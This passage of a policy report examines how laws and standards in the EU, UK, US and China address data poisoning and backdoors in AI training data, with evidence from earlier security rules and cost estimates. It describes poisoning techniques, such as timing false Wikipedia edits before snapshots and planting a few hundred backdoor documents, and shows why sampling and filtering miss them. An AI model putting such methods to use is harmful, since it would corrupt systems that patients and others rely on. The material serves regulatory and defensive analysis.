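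### Evidence from earlier security rules

The HIPAA Security Rule requires American hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient records. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, examined 243 hospitals using a statistical model that estimates together how compliance affects breaches and how breaches affect compliance. In hospitals with well-developed security operations, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. The security firm Kroll, in *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, reported from the same researchers' work that compliance improved protection at the hospitals with the weakest security. This is roughly what one would expect from a minimum standard, which requires nothing new of organisations that already exceed it.

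Some hospitals adopt security practices symbolically, to satisfy outsiders. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compared them with hospitals that had made such practices part of their daily work, analysing more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches overall. According to a summary from the lead author's university, Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, symbolic adopters did not use their systems effectively to stop breaches, and even the serious adopters benefited only after a delay. An AI rule that counted tools or documents could have the same result if, for example, a hospital bought a poisoning scanner and filed the certificate but never read the alerts.

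Neither study measures what HIPAA itself achieved. The rule applied across the whole country, which leaves no similar group of unregulated hospitals for comparison.

Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* describes a study of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates and got better value for money than those that invested in response to one. This is some evidence for preventing poisoning instead of waiting for the first scandal. It is weaker evidence for compulsion, because hospitals that plan ahead are probably better managed in other ways, and a law that forces hospitals to spend money would not necessarily improve their management.

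Comiter used the payment-card standard, PCI DSS, as his model. It is a contractual requirement rather than a law. Card companies impose it on businesses that handle card payments, which can face penalties if they fail to comply. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a tool to detect violations, scanned 1,203 shopping websites with it, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. In 2013 criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, even though it had been certified as compliant.

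The scan shows that a rule can be compulsory for years without most businesses fully obeying it, though it could not measure whether shops would have been even less secure without PCI DSS. The researchers could find these faults from outside with an automatic tool. A backdoor is much harder to find, so if an AI standard relied on similar certificates, insecure systems would probably pass more easily.

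Breach-notification laws are a lighter approach that lets companies choose their own security measures but requires them to tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. Legislators hoped that victims would protect themselves and that companies would spend more on security to avoid the embarrassment of reporting a breach. American states passed these laws at different times, and 45 had one by the end of 2009, so Romanosky and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. They used identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

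Romanosky and colleagues found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They estimated that breaches caused at most 35% of identity theft with a known source, so the fall would be only about 2% of the total. The estimate of the laws' effect also changed during the research. It was 2% in an early version with data up to 2007, which Schneier described in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, and 5.7% in a later draft. The benefit was probably real but small. Low penalties may have limited it, since the maximum was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida.

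A law that made organisations report poisoning would probably achieve less at first than data breach notification laws. A hospital that loses a laptop full of patient records knows the laptop is gone, but it may not know that one of its models has been poisoned. Notification would also help victims less. People can freeze their credit after a data theft, but a patient who learns of the poisoning after receiving the wrong treatment can't undo that treatment.

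Reports of poisoning would probably rise after a new law because the law itself would lead more companies to report, and critics could mistake this for failure. Breach disclosure laws had the same effect on reported breaches, so Romanosky and colleagues instead measured identity theft, using the complaints that victims sent to the FTC. Poisoning has no comparable independent measure, so a government would need to start its own measurements before the rule took effect, perhaps by testing a random sample of systems.

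These results support a short compulsory list of controls that an inspector can test, aimed mainly at organisations that do very little. They give much less support to a broad duty that a company can meet by obtaining a certificate.

### What compliance would cost

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated the cost of the Act's high-risk rules for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000.

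| Cost | Who pays | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–€7,000 |
| Verifying that the system meets them | Provider | €3,000–€7,500 |
| Human oversight, where appropriate | Deployer | €5,000–€8,000 a year |

The provider's two costs total €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price. They cover all the requirements for a high-risk system, including documentation and accuracy, so security against poisoning accounts for only part of them. The Commission made the estimate before legislators amended the proposal and before anyone had complied with it, so actual costs could differ considerably.

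At the upper figure, the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of about €1.5 million for every 100 systems. One serious medical error or wrongful imprisonment could come close to that, but nobody knows how often poisoning would cause one. The rules' other benefits, such as fewer accidental errors, also count, so the case for the whole package doesn't depend on poisoning alone.

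An average cost per system understates the burden on small firms. A provider of high-risk AI also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities that covers the whole company. The Commission's supporting study, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated that a firm without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A large manufacturer of medical devices probably has such a system already and can spread the cost over many products. A start-up selling its first product for €170,000 would spend more on the set-up alone than it earned from the sale.

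Banerjee and Aarne avoided this problem by limiting their proposal to the most advanced developers. That limit makes sense for national security, which was their concern, but it would not suit a standard for healthcare or policing, where a company with ten employees might supply the model that reads a hospital's scans. The patient runs the same risk whatever the supplier's size, and an attacker may well prefer a supplier with no security staff.

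Comiter thought that regulators should adapt the requirements to different kinds of organisation. A practical way to do this is to base them on the cost of each control. Any company can afford to record its data sources, restrict who may edit them and publish a hash of its model, and a regulator could supply free templates and tools. Hiring an independent team to try to poison the training process costs far more, so a regulator could require this only for large developers and for the uses where a mistake would do the most damage.

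## What the EU AI Act requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act makes protection against poisoning compulsory for high-risk systems, but nobody has to comply with that part yet. The EU passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the high-risk duties and changes some of the rules on who has to meet them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. The Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. It does not cover purely military or national security systems.

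### Two routes to high-risk status

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, essential services and law enforcement. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk, even if its developer gives it away under an open-source licence.

Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

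| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes | Annex I |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | Annex III |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | Annex III |
| Detection of financial fraud | No | Exception in Annex III |
| Matching faces in a crowd against a police database | Yes, where the law allows it at all | Annex III |
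| Face recognition that only confirms a person's claimed identity | No | Exception in Annex III |

Because the Act makes an exception for fraud detection, its duty to guard against poisoning does not cover one of the most likely targets. Banks still have a reason to guard against it, since their own money is at stake, but if a poisoned detector wrongly freezes a customer's account, the Act does not protect the customer.

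A provider can also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system might perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must register it and write down the reasoning for the decision, which authorities can ask to see. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

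The exemption increases the risk from poisoning because a provider will naturally judge a system by how it is supposed to behave. For example, a tool that sorts case files for an official looks harmless, but a backdoor could make it send certain files to the bottom of the pile.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the Annex I route. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery into the same group as cars, aircraft and trains, for which the Act's requirements apply only once the EU has written them into each sector's laws.

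Medical devices stay under the Act for now. But the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where it can lift particular requirements because a product law already gives equal protection. In principle, this could include the requirement on poisoning, so a company that makes AI for reading medical scans can't yet be sure which law it will have to follow on this point.

### Providers, deployers and suppliers

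Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must manage risks, control its data, document the AI system and make it accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system and must pass a conformity assessment before the AI system goes on sale. If the AI system later turns out not to comply, the provider must correct, withdraw or recall it. The European Union now lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a quality management system in a simplified way, which only the very smallest could do before.

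A deployer, such as a hospital, has lighter duties. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers people, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It does not have to test a purchased model for backdoors.

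An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring model for its own use. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or starts using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that retrains a purchased AI system for reading scans on its own patients' records could therefore take on all the provider's duties. If the original provider planned for such retraining in its conformity assessment, the hospital remains a deployer.

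Suppliers to the provider have fewer obligations. A firm that supplies a model, a tool or a service such as labelling must sign a written agreement with the provider that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A start-up that downloads a free image model for its scan reader is therefore responsible for the result but cannot require the model's maker to disclose anything about the training data.

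Much of the provider's work is paperwork. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters classify each one. Most called for procedures or documents, and only a minority directly addressed a risk specific to AI. The count does not show how much each requirement matters, since giving the provider's contact details counts as much as guarding against poisoning. Still, hospitals have adopted security practices for show under earlier rules, and a law with so many procedural requirements could encourage the same habit.

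### Article 10: data governance

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, tune and test a model. It deals mainly with quality and bias and does not mention poisoning, but several of its phrases matter for security.

The provider's data management must cover how it collected the data, "the origin of data", and how it prepared the data, including labelling and cleaning. Annex IV adds that the technical documentation must describe the provenance of the training data "where relevant". Together these requirements amount to a basic provenance record, but neither calls for a signed log or a hash, so a provider could comply with a written description that nobody can verify.

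The requirement that data be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" is aimed at honest mistakes, such as using data only from patients at a single city hospital. A separate paragraph requires providers to take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

The Act requires data sets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete." A wrong label is an error whether an attacker or a careless worker introduced it, so a provider that barely looks for errors breaks this rule. The completeness requirement helps against attackers who delete records. But the rule requires only effort, so a provider that searched carefully and still missed 250 poisoned documents would probably have complied. Some poisoned text also contains no error that a reviewer could identify.

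The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, which excludes a hospital AI assistant's folder of clinical guidelines. The folder probably counts as "input data", which deployers must keep relevant and representative if they control it. Article 10 does not explicitly require anyone to protect the folder from tampering.

### Article 15(5): cybersecurity

Article 15(5) begins with a general requirement that high-risk systems be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit their weaknesses to change their use, output or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares this with Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. It concludes that the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because providers have more control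 over their own mistakes than over outsiders.

The security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues interpret these as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and note that the Act allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. A provider must also consider the state of the art, so a defence that was good enough in 2027 may not be in 2030. The Act does not specify how many attacks a system must withstand.

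Article 15(5) also covers attacks specific to AI. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning. This list covers the whole course of an attack, so a provider that filters its data but has no plan for a poisoned model has met only part of the requirement.

The words "where appropriate" give providers limited discretion. Nolte and colleagues read the sentence as a binding duty to assess the training data, the pre-trained components, the model and its inputs one by one. On this reading, a provider could omit a measure against model poisoning if it used no pre-trained model. But if strangers had supplied most of its data, it could hardly omit measures against data poisoning because they were expensive. The dispute will be over cases in between, such as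 a small firm that trains on records from a single trusted hospital. The phrase leaves unclear whether that firm needs an expensive poisoning test or only good access controls.

The definitions are also narrow. Data poisoning here means manipulating "the training data set", and model poisoning means manipulating pre-trained components "used in training". Neither definition covers an intruder who swaps the finished model file or alters the folder of guidelines. The general duty of resilience should cover both attacks, but it does not include the list of five steps. The article also mentions "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues find vague and say has no established meaning in machine learning.

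The 2026 amendment added another way to comply. A high-risk system now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, and meets that law's conditions. According to the amendment's preamble, this restates an existing rule, which applies only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. Ordinary software security may therefore not be enough to deal with poisoning.

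### An employee who corrupts records

Suppose a hospital clerk falsifies diagnoses in patient files that she is entitled to edit, and the company that makes the hospital's scan reader later trains it on those files. The Act can reasonably be read to cover her as an "unauthorised third party", though this is not obvious. She is a third party to the company because she works for the hospital, and the hospital authorised her to edit the files but not to falsify them. If one of the company's own data engineers did the same thing, he would be much harder to call a third party.

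A regulator could rely instead on the sentence about poisoning, which requires measures against attacks on the training data without specifying who the attacker must be. The company would reply that this sentence only spells out the general duty, which concerns outsiders. No court has decided the point, because the duty does not apply yet.

Nolte and colleagues divide Article 15 by intention, with paragraph 4 covering accidents and paragraph 5 covering deliberate attacks. If a court accepted that division and also read "third parties" strictly, neither paragraph would cover the dishonest engineer. They explain the softer rule on attacks by the difficulty of controlling outsiders, but the company hired the engineer and can supervise him. They also point out that the AI Act accepts certificates issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines a cyber threat as any event or action that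 could damage a system. That definition would include the engineer's actions and supports a broader reading.

The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC does not settle the matter. It refers to "unauthorized third parties" in the introduction and "malicious third parties" in the definition of cybersecurity. "Malicious" describes the clerk better than "unauthorized", but both phrases include "third parties".

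Protection against insiders also depends largely on organisational measures, such as having a second person approve changes to records. Article 15(5) refers only to technical solutions, whereas the EU's data protection law and its NIS 2 cybersecurity directive require organisational measures too. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act implicitly requires providers to take such measures. They see a partial remedy in Article 26, which requires deployers to take organisational measures to follow the instructions for use. But Article 26 adds little if those instructions don't cover who may edit patient files.

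Articles 9, 10 and 17 help more. Under Article 9, a provider must identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, and a dishonest employee is surely foreseeable. Under Article 17, it must have written procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data, and name the staff responsible for them. An inspector could use these duties to ask about access controls. The wrongly labelled files would also be errors under Article 10, whoever created them.

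A provider would therefore be unwise to ignore the risk that its own staff will tamper with the data. But an authority acting against a provider that did so would have to rely on several general duties. Lawmakers elsewhere could avoid this problem by requiring protection against anyone who tampers with the data, including people with lawful access.

### Systems built on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer did not train it for. The Act has separate rules for these models and requires cybersecurity only for those with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a model trained with fewer can also be classified as having systemic risk. The largest models in the 2025 pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens.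 At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/500 of the threshold.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and test the model by simulating attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that this includes protection against poisoning, although the Act does not state this explicitly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive cybersecurity measures, while the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse.

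When a company builds a high-risk system on one of these models, both sets of rules apply. The developer is responsible for securing the model, and the company must meet Articles 10 and 15 for the system as a whole. For example, a company that fine-tunes a large language model to triage emergency patients can check its own fine-tuning data, but it cannot inspect the web pages the developer used for pretraining, where an attacker could have planted a backdoor. The Act's definition of training data is broad enough to include those pages. The company may therefore have to account for data it has never seen, and will depend on what the developer agrees to disclose in their contract.

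If the model does not count as posing a systemic risk, its developer has no cybersecurity duty under the Act, and the company alone is responsible. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool on its own initiative is in a worse position, because it becomes the tool's provider and the chatbot's provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that the chatbot should not be converted to a high-risk use.

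### The postponed timetable

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

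A triage system will thus have to comply eight months before a scan reader in the same hospital.

Many systems already on the market will have longer to comply, and some may never have to. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the European Union, a company that sells a single copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

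This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged. In 2029, a private clinic could buy a scan reader that no one had to protect against poisoning under the Act. Its maker might even put off a safer redesign, because that would make the full set of duties apply. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design.

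### The late standards

The EU postponed the dates largely because the technical standards for the AI Act were not ready. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by 30 April 2025, but both missed the deadline. The EU also blamed delays in setting up national authorities, and concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs too much.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 listed in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue. The committee must then deal with the comments from the enquiry, so the text may change. The draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard yet.

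The catalogue entry gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, more than 20 months after the Commission's original deadline. If CEN and CENELEC keep to that date, providers of Annex III systems will have less than 11 months to apply the standard before their duties begin. After publication, the Commission must still assess the standard and cite it in the Official Journal before providers who apply it gain the presumption of conformity.

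If the standard is delayed again, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. It may do so when the standards bodies miss their deadline and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The duties will apply on the new dates even if neither document is ready. A provider without either will have to work out for itself what "appropriate" protection against poisoning means and defend its answer to the authorities.

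## What the United Kingdom, the United States and China require

Outside the EU, many of the most detailed rules on data poisoning are formally voluntary. The United Kingdom wrote a code of practice that later became a European standard, and both are voluntary. In the United States, federal agencies advise civilian organisations, but Congress has told the Pentagon to require protection against poisoning in its contracts. China classes its standards as recommended, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has little choice about following them.

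### The United Kingdom's code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the code. The government wanted the code to become an international standard, so it took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published it in December 2025, with very few changes, as European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*.

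The standard applies to any AI system that someone intends to deploy, so it includes the fraud detectors that the EU AI Act exempts. Most of the responsibility falls on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model. System operators, such as hospitals, build it into their own infrastructure or keep it running. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator (AI News, 2026).

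The UK government added the role of data custodian after a public consultation. The role is useful against poisoning because the company that trains a model often doesn't control the records it learns from. A hospital that supplies patient files to the maker of a model that reads scans would be a data custodian. The hospital, unlike the maker, could supervise a clerk who might falsify diagnoses. The standard requires custodians to track their data, control its versions and check the data they have access to. The AI Act has no equivalent role.

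All 13 principles have some bearing on training data. The table gives one relevant provision from each.

| Principle | Provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | Organisations train staff in threats to AI | Required |
| 2. Secure design | Developers keep an audit trail of datasets and models | Required |
| 3. Threats and risks | Developers and operators consider data poisoning when they analyse threats | Recommended |
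| 4. Human responsibility | Developers verify that the data custodian's security controls are in place | Recommended |
| 5. Protecting assets | All three groups check and clean data, and repeat this when user feedback changes the model | Required |
| 6. Infrastructure | Developers keep non-public training data only in separate training and development environments | Required |
| 7. Supply chain | Operators justify in writing any use of poorly documented models or components | Required |
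| 8. Documentation | Developers record where public training data came from | Required |
| 9. Testing | Developers and operators use independent security testers | Recommended |
| 10. Communication | Operators tell users how their data will be used, for example in retraining | Required |
| 11. Updates | Developers test a major update as if it were a new model | Recommended |
| 12. Monitoring | Operators study their logs for signs of poisoning or drift | Recommended |
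| 13. Disposal | Developers and operators involve data custodians and delete data securely | Required |

Principle 8 deals with poisoning most directly. Developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all", so they must document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends that they record at least the web address of each page and the date and time they copied it. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text during a particular week, a developer can check whether it copied pages from that site then.

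Such a record does not show what a page contained. If the website's owner has since changed the page and the developer kept no copy, nobody can establish what the model learned from it. The standard requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, but not of the training data.

The standard recommends, but does not require, considering poisoning as a threat and searching logs for it. It does require developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which include data poisoning under its definition, but it does not specify how well a system must withstand them. It defines data poisoning narrowly, as someone introducing malicious data into a training dataset. Read literally, this definition leaves out an employee who deletes records and an intruder who edits the clinical guidelines that a hospital's AI assistant looks up.

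### Why a European standard is not a law

When ETSI adopts a European standard, national standards bodies must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Their deadline for EN 304 223 was 30 September 2026. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry gives "None" for related directives or regulations.

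A company can ignore EN 304 223 without breaking the law. The European Commission could give the standard legal effect by citing it as a harmonised standard, but it asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, and their cybersecurity draft is a separate document. A provider that follows EN 304 223 currently gains no presumption of conformity with the Act, although it could use the standard as evidence that it took reasonable care.

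The standard binds a firm only if the firm has agreed to follow it, perhaps because a customer insisted. AI News nevertheless wrote that the financial firm in its example faces "strict obligations" under the standard.

British organisations must obey existing laws, such as data protection law when their training records contain personal data. According to Mishcon de Reya, the government does not currently plan a general AI law. It has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in October 2026. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots.

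On 12 October, ministers promised to explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later, they proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). More detailed regulations are due to follow. The October plans focus on incidents and on AI systems that escape human control, and do not mention training data.

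### American guidance for civilian organisations

NIST's catalogue of attacks gives companies a shared vocabulary but imposes no duties. ETSI cites the 2023 edition, which NIST has since replaced. Federal agencies must apply NIST's general list of security controls, SP 800-53, to their own systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of that list adapted to AI, including one for organisations that fine-tune predictive models. A private hospital or bank can decide whether to use them.

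The fullest American advice on poisoning is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners. It is not binding either. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA writes only that federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the guidance.

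The NSA and its partners suggest different precautions for different kinds of web data. For a public dataset that consists of web addresses, they suggest that the compiler attach a hash to each item and that users discard any download that doesn't match its hash. This would defeat an attacker who bought a lapsed address and replaced the pictures there, provided the compiler calculated the hashes before the change.

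Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month, at known times. Someone can make a false edit shortly before a page is copied, and the edit enters the dataset even if volunteers correct the live page soon afterwards. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. They suggest copying the pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them. Neither measure will stop a subtle edit that looks correct to a reviewer.

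For pages gathered from the wider web, the agencies suggest relying on information only when it appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid such data. A small medical software company that took this advice would probably start from a large developer's pre-trained model and depend on that developer's checks. This is why the agencies also want the makers of such models to give evidence that their filters work.

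Some of the agencies' advice soon became outdated. They recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found in pretraining experiments that extra clean data gave language models almost no protection against a simple backdoor. The advice may still help against general corruption of the data, but a law that copied it in May 2025 would have required companies to spend money on a measure that fails against one of the most serious attacks. The agencies thought it "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering the largest models' training data.

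### American defence contracts

Congress has gone further for the armed forces, while the EU AI Act excludes purely military systems. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, addresses AI security in two sections.

Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses. The policy must cover risks including counterfeit parts, data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days, which ran out in mid-June 2026. The Pentagon also had to review its current practices and report the gaps to Congress by 31 August (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*). Neither duty applies to the companies that supply the department.

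Section 1513, which is aimed at suppliers, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* quotes the requirement to address "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" in supply chains. According to a summary of US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must adapt the requirements to their costs and benefits.

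According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, once the framework exists, the Pentagon must incorporate it into its purchasing regulations and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for assessing contractors that handle certain kinds of sensitive data. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon would then have to comply. The act itself lists no controls for contractors to follow, so their duties begin only when their contracts include the framework.

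This method gives the government leverage over large suppliers, as Comiter intended when he proposed using its purchasing power. It also leaves most hospitals and banks without any rights. A company might sell the same image-recognition model to the army and a hospital and protect it equally well for both, but if the company took less care with the hospital's version, the hospital could not enforce the army's contract.

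### China's standards and the filing of AI services

In April 2025 China issued three national standards on generative AI, covering the safety of services, the data used for pretraining and fine-tuning, and the labelling of data. All three carry the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard. The standard on services, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its catalogue entry, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also lists it as recommended.

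The Interim Measures, a separate regulation from 2023, are compulsory. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities if their public AI services could shape opinion or mobilise people. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the security requirements as a supporting document that made the regulation's duties more specific.

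The final standard supports filing and registration, according to its introduction in CSET's 2026 translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company could in theory protect its data another way, but it would have to persuade officials who can refer to the standard's figures.

The standard applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The company behind a medical chatbot must therefore take security measures that suit the risk. The standard does not cover a scan reader used inside a hospital or a bank's fraud detector, because neither generates content for the public.

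Unlike ETSI, the Chinese authorities set numerical limits for training data.

| What the company or assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
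| Records for data the company collected itself | 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |

The content checks look mainly for forbidden material. An annex lists 29 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity, discrimination, and violations of copyright or privacy. The list also includes false and harmful information, so a reviewer might reject an obviously dangerous medical claim. But a poisoned document can pair a harmless trigger with ordinary text and contain nothing on the list. CSET used "safety" instead of "security" in most of its translation because the original text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not sabotage.

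Even reviewers who could recognise a poisoned document would seldom see one in a large dataset. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, the number that worked in the 2025 pretraining experiments. If reviewers choose 4,000 of the dataset's N documents at random, the chance that they pick at least one poisoned document is about 1 − (1 − 4,000/N)^250.

| Documents in the dataset | Poisoned documents expected in the sample | Chance of at least one |
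|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Finding one poisoned document would not make the dataset fail, because a 96% pass rate allows 160 unacceptable items in 4,000. In a dataset of ten million documents, the software check would examine at least a million, including about 25 of the poisoned ones. It would probably miss them, because it relies on keywords and on models trained to recognise forbidden content.

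The rules on origin and labelling are more useful against poisoning. If a company downloads pictures from a public list of web addresses, the standard treats them as data the company collected itself and requires it to keep collection records. The company may use bought data only if the seller provides commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material. For any labelling task, one person must label the data and another must review it, so a dishonest labeller would need the reviewer to be careless or complicit.

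The standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652, appears to address poisoning more directly. Its 2024 draft, which CSET translated in 2025 as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, lists data poisoning as a risk. The draft would require companies to attach source information to every item, such as a web address or the identification number of the user who supplied it. Companies would also have to use several sources for each type of data and keep logs that allow an auditor to trace important operations. The final version may differ, and CSET had found no public copy of its full text by November 2025.

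Unlike EN 304 223, GB/T 45654 also has an explicit rule on backdoors. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or unlearning. But under the suggested assessment method, the assessor reads the company's technical plans and inspection records and does not test the model, so a company could pass with a scan that a careful attacker can evade. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, since those in *Malice in Agentland* survived training on thousands of clean examples.

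CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A company that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat its safety assessment after each important change, and may be tempted to reuse the old paperwork.

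## Writing a requirement for training data: records of origin, access and screening

The EU AI Act, the British code and China's standards all call for some record of where training data came from, but they are less specific about who may change the data afterwards. A rule to prevent poisoning could require developers to list their data sources, keep a history of each dataset, restrict who can change it, preserve a copy of what they trained on, and screen that copy for suspicious items. Inspectors can verify most of this directly, but not the screening, because even good filters miss poisoned data and flag a lot of clean data.

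### Who can change the data

In its non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers start by listing a system's assets, such as datasets, models and software tools, and separately listing everyone who works with them. Providers then combine the lists into a table of who has access to what. AESIA's example is a small company whose system decides on applications for public aid. Some employees do several jobs, so the company records their access in an ordinary office program and then uses a commercial tool to enforce access limits.

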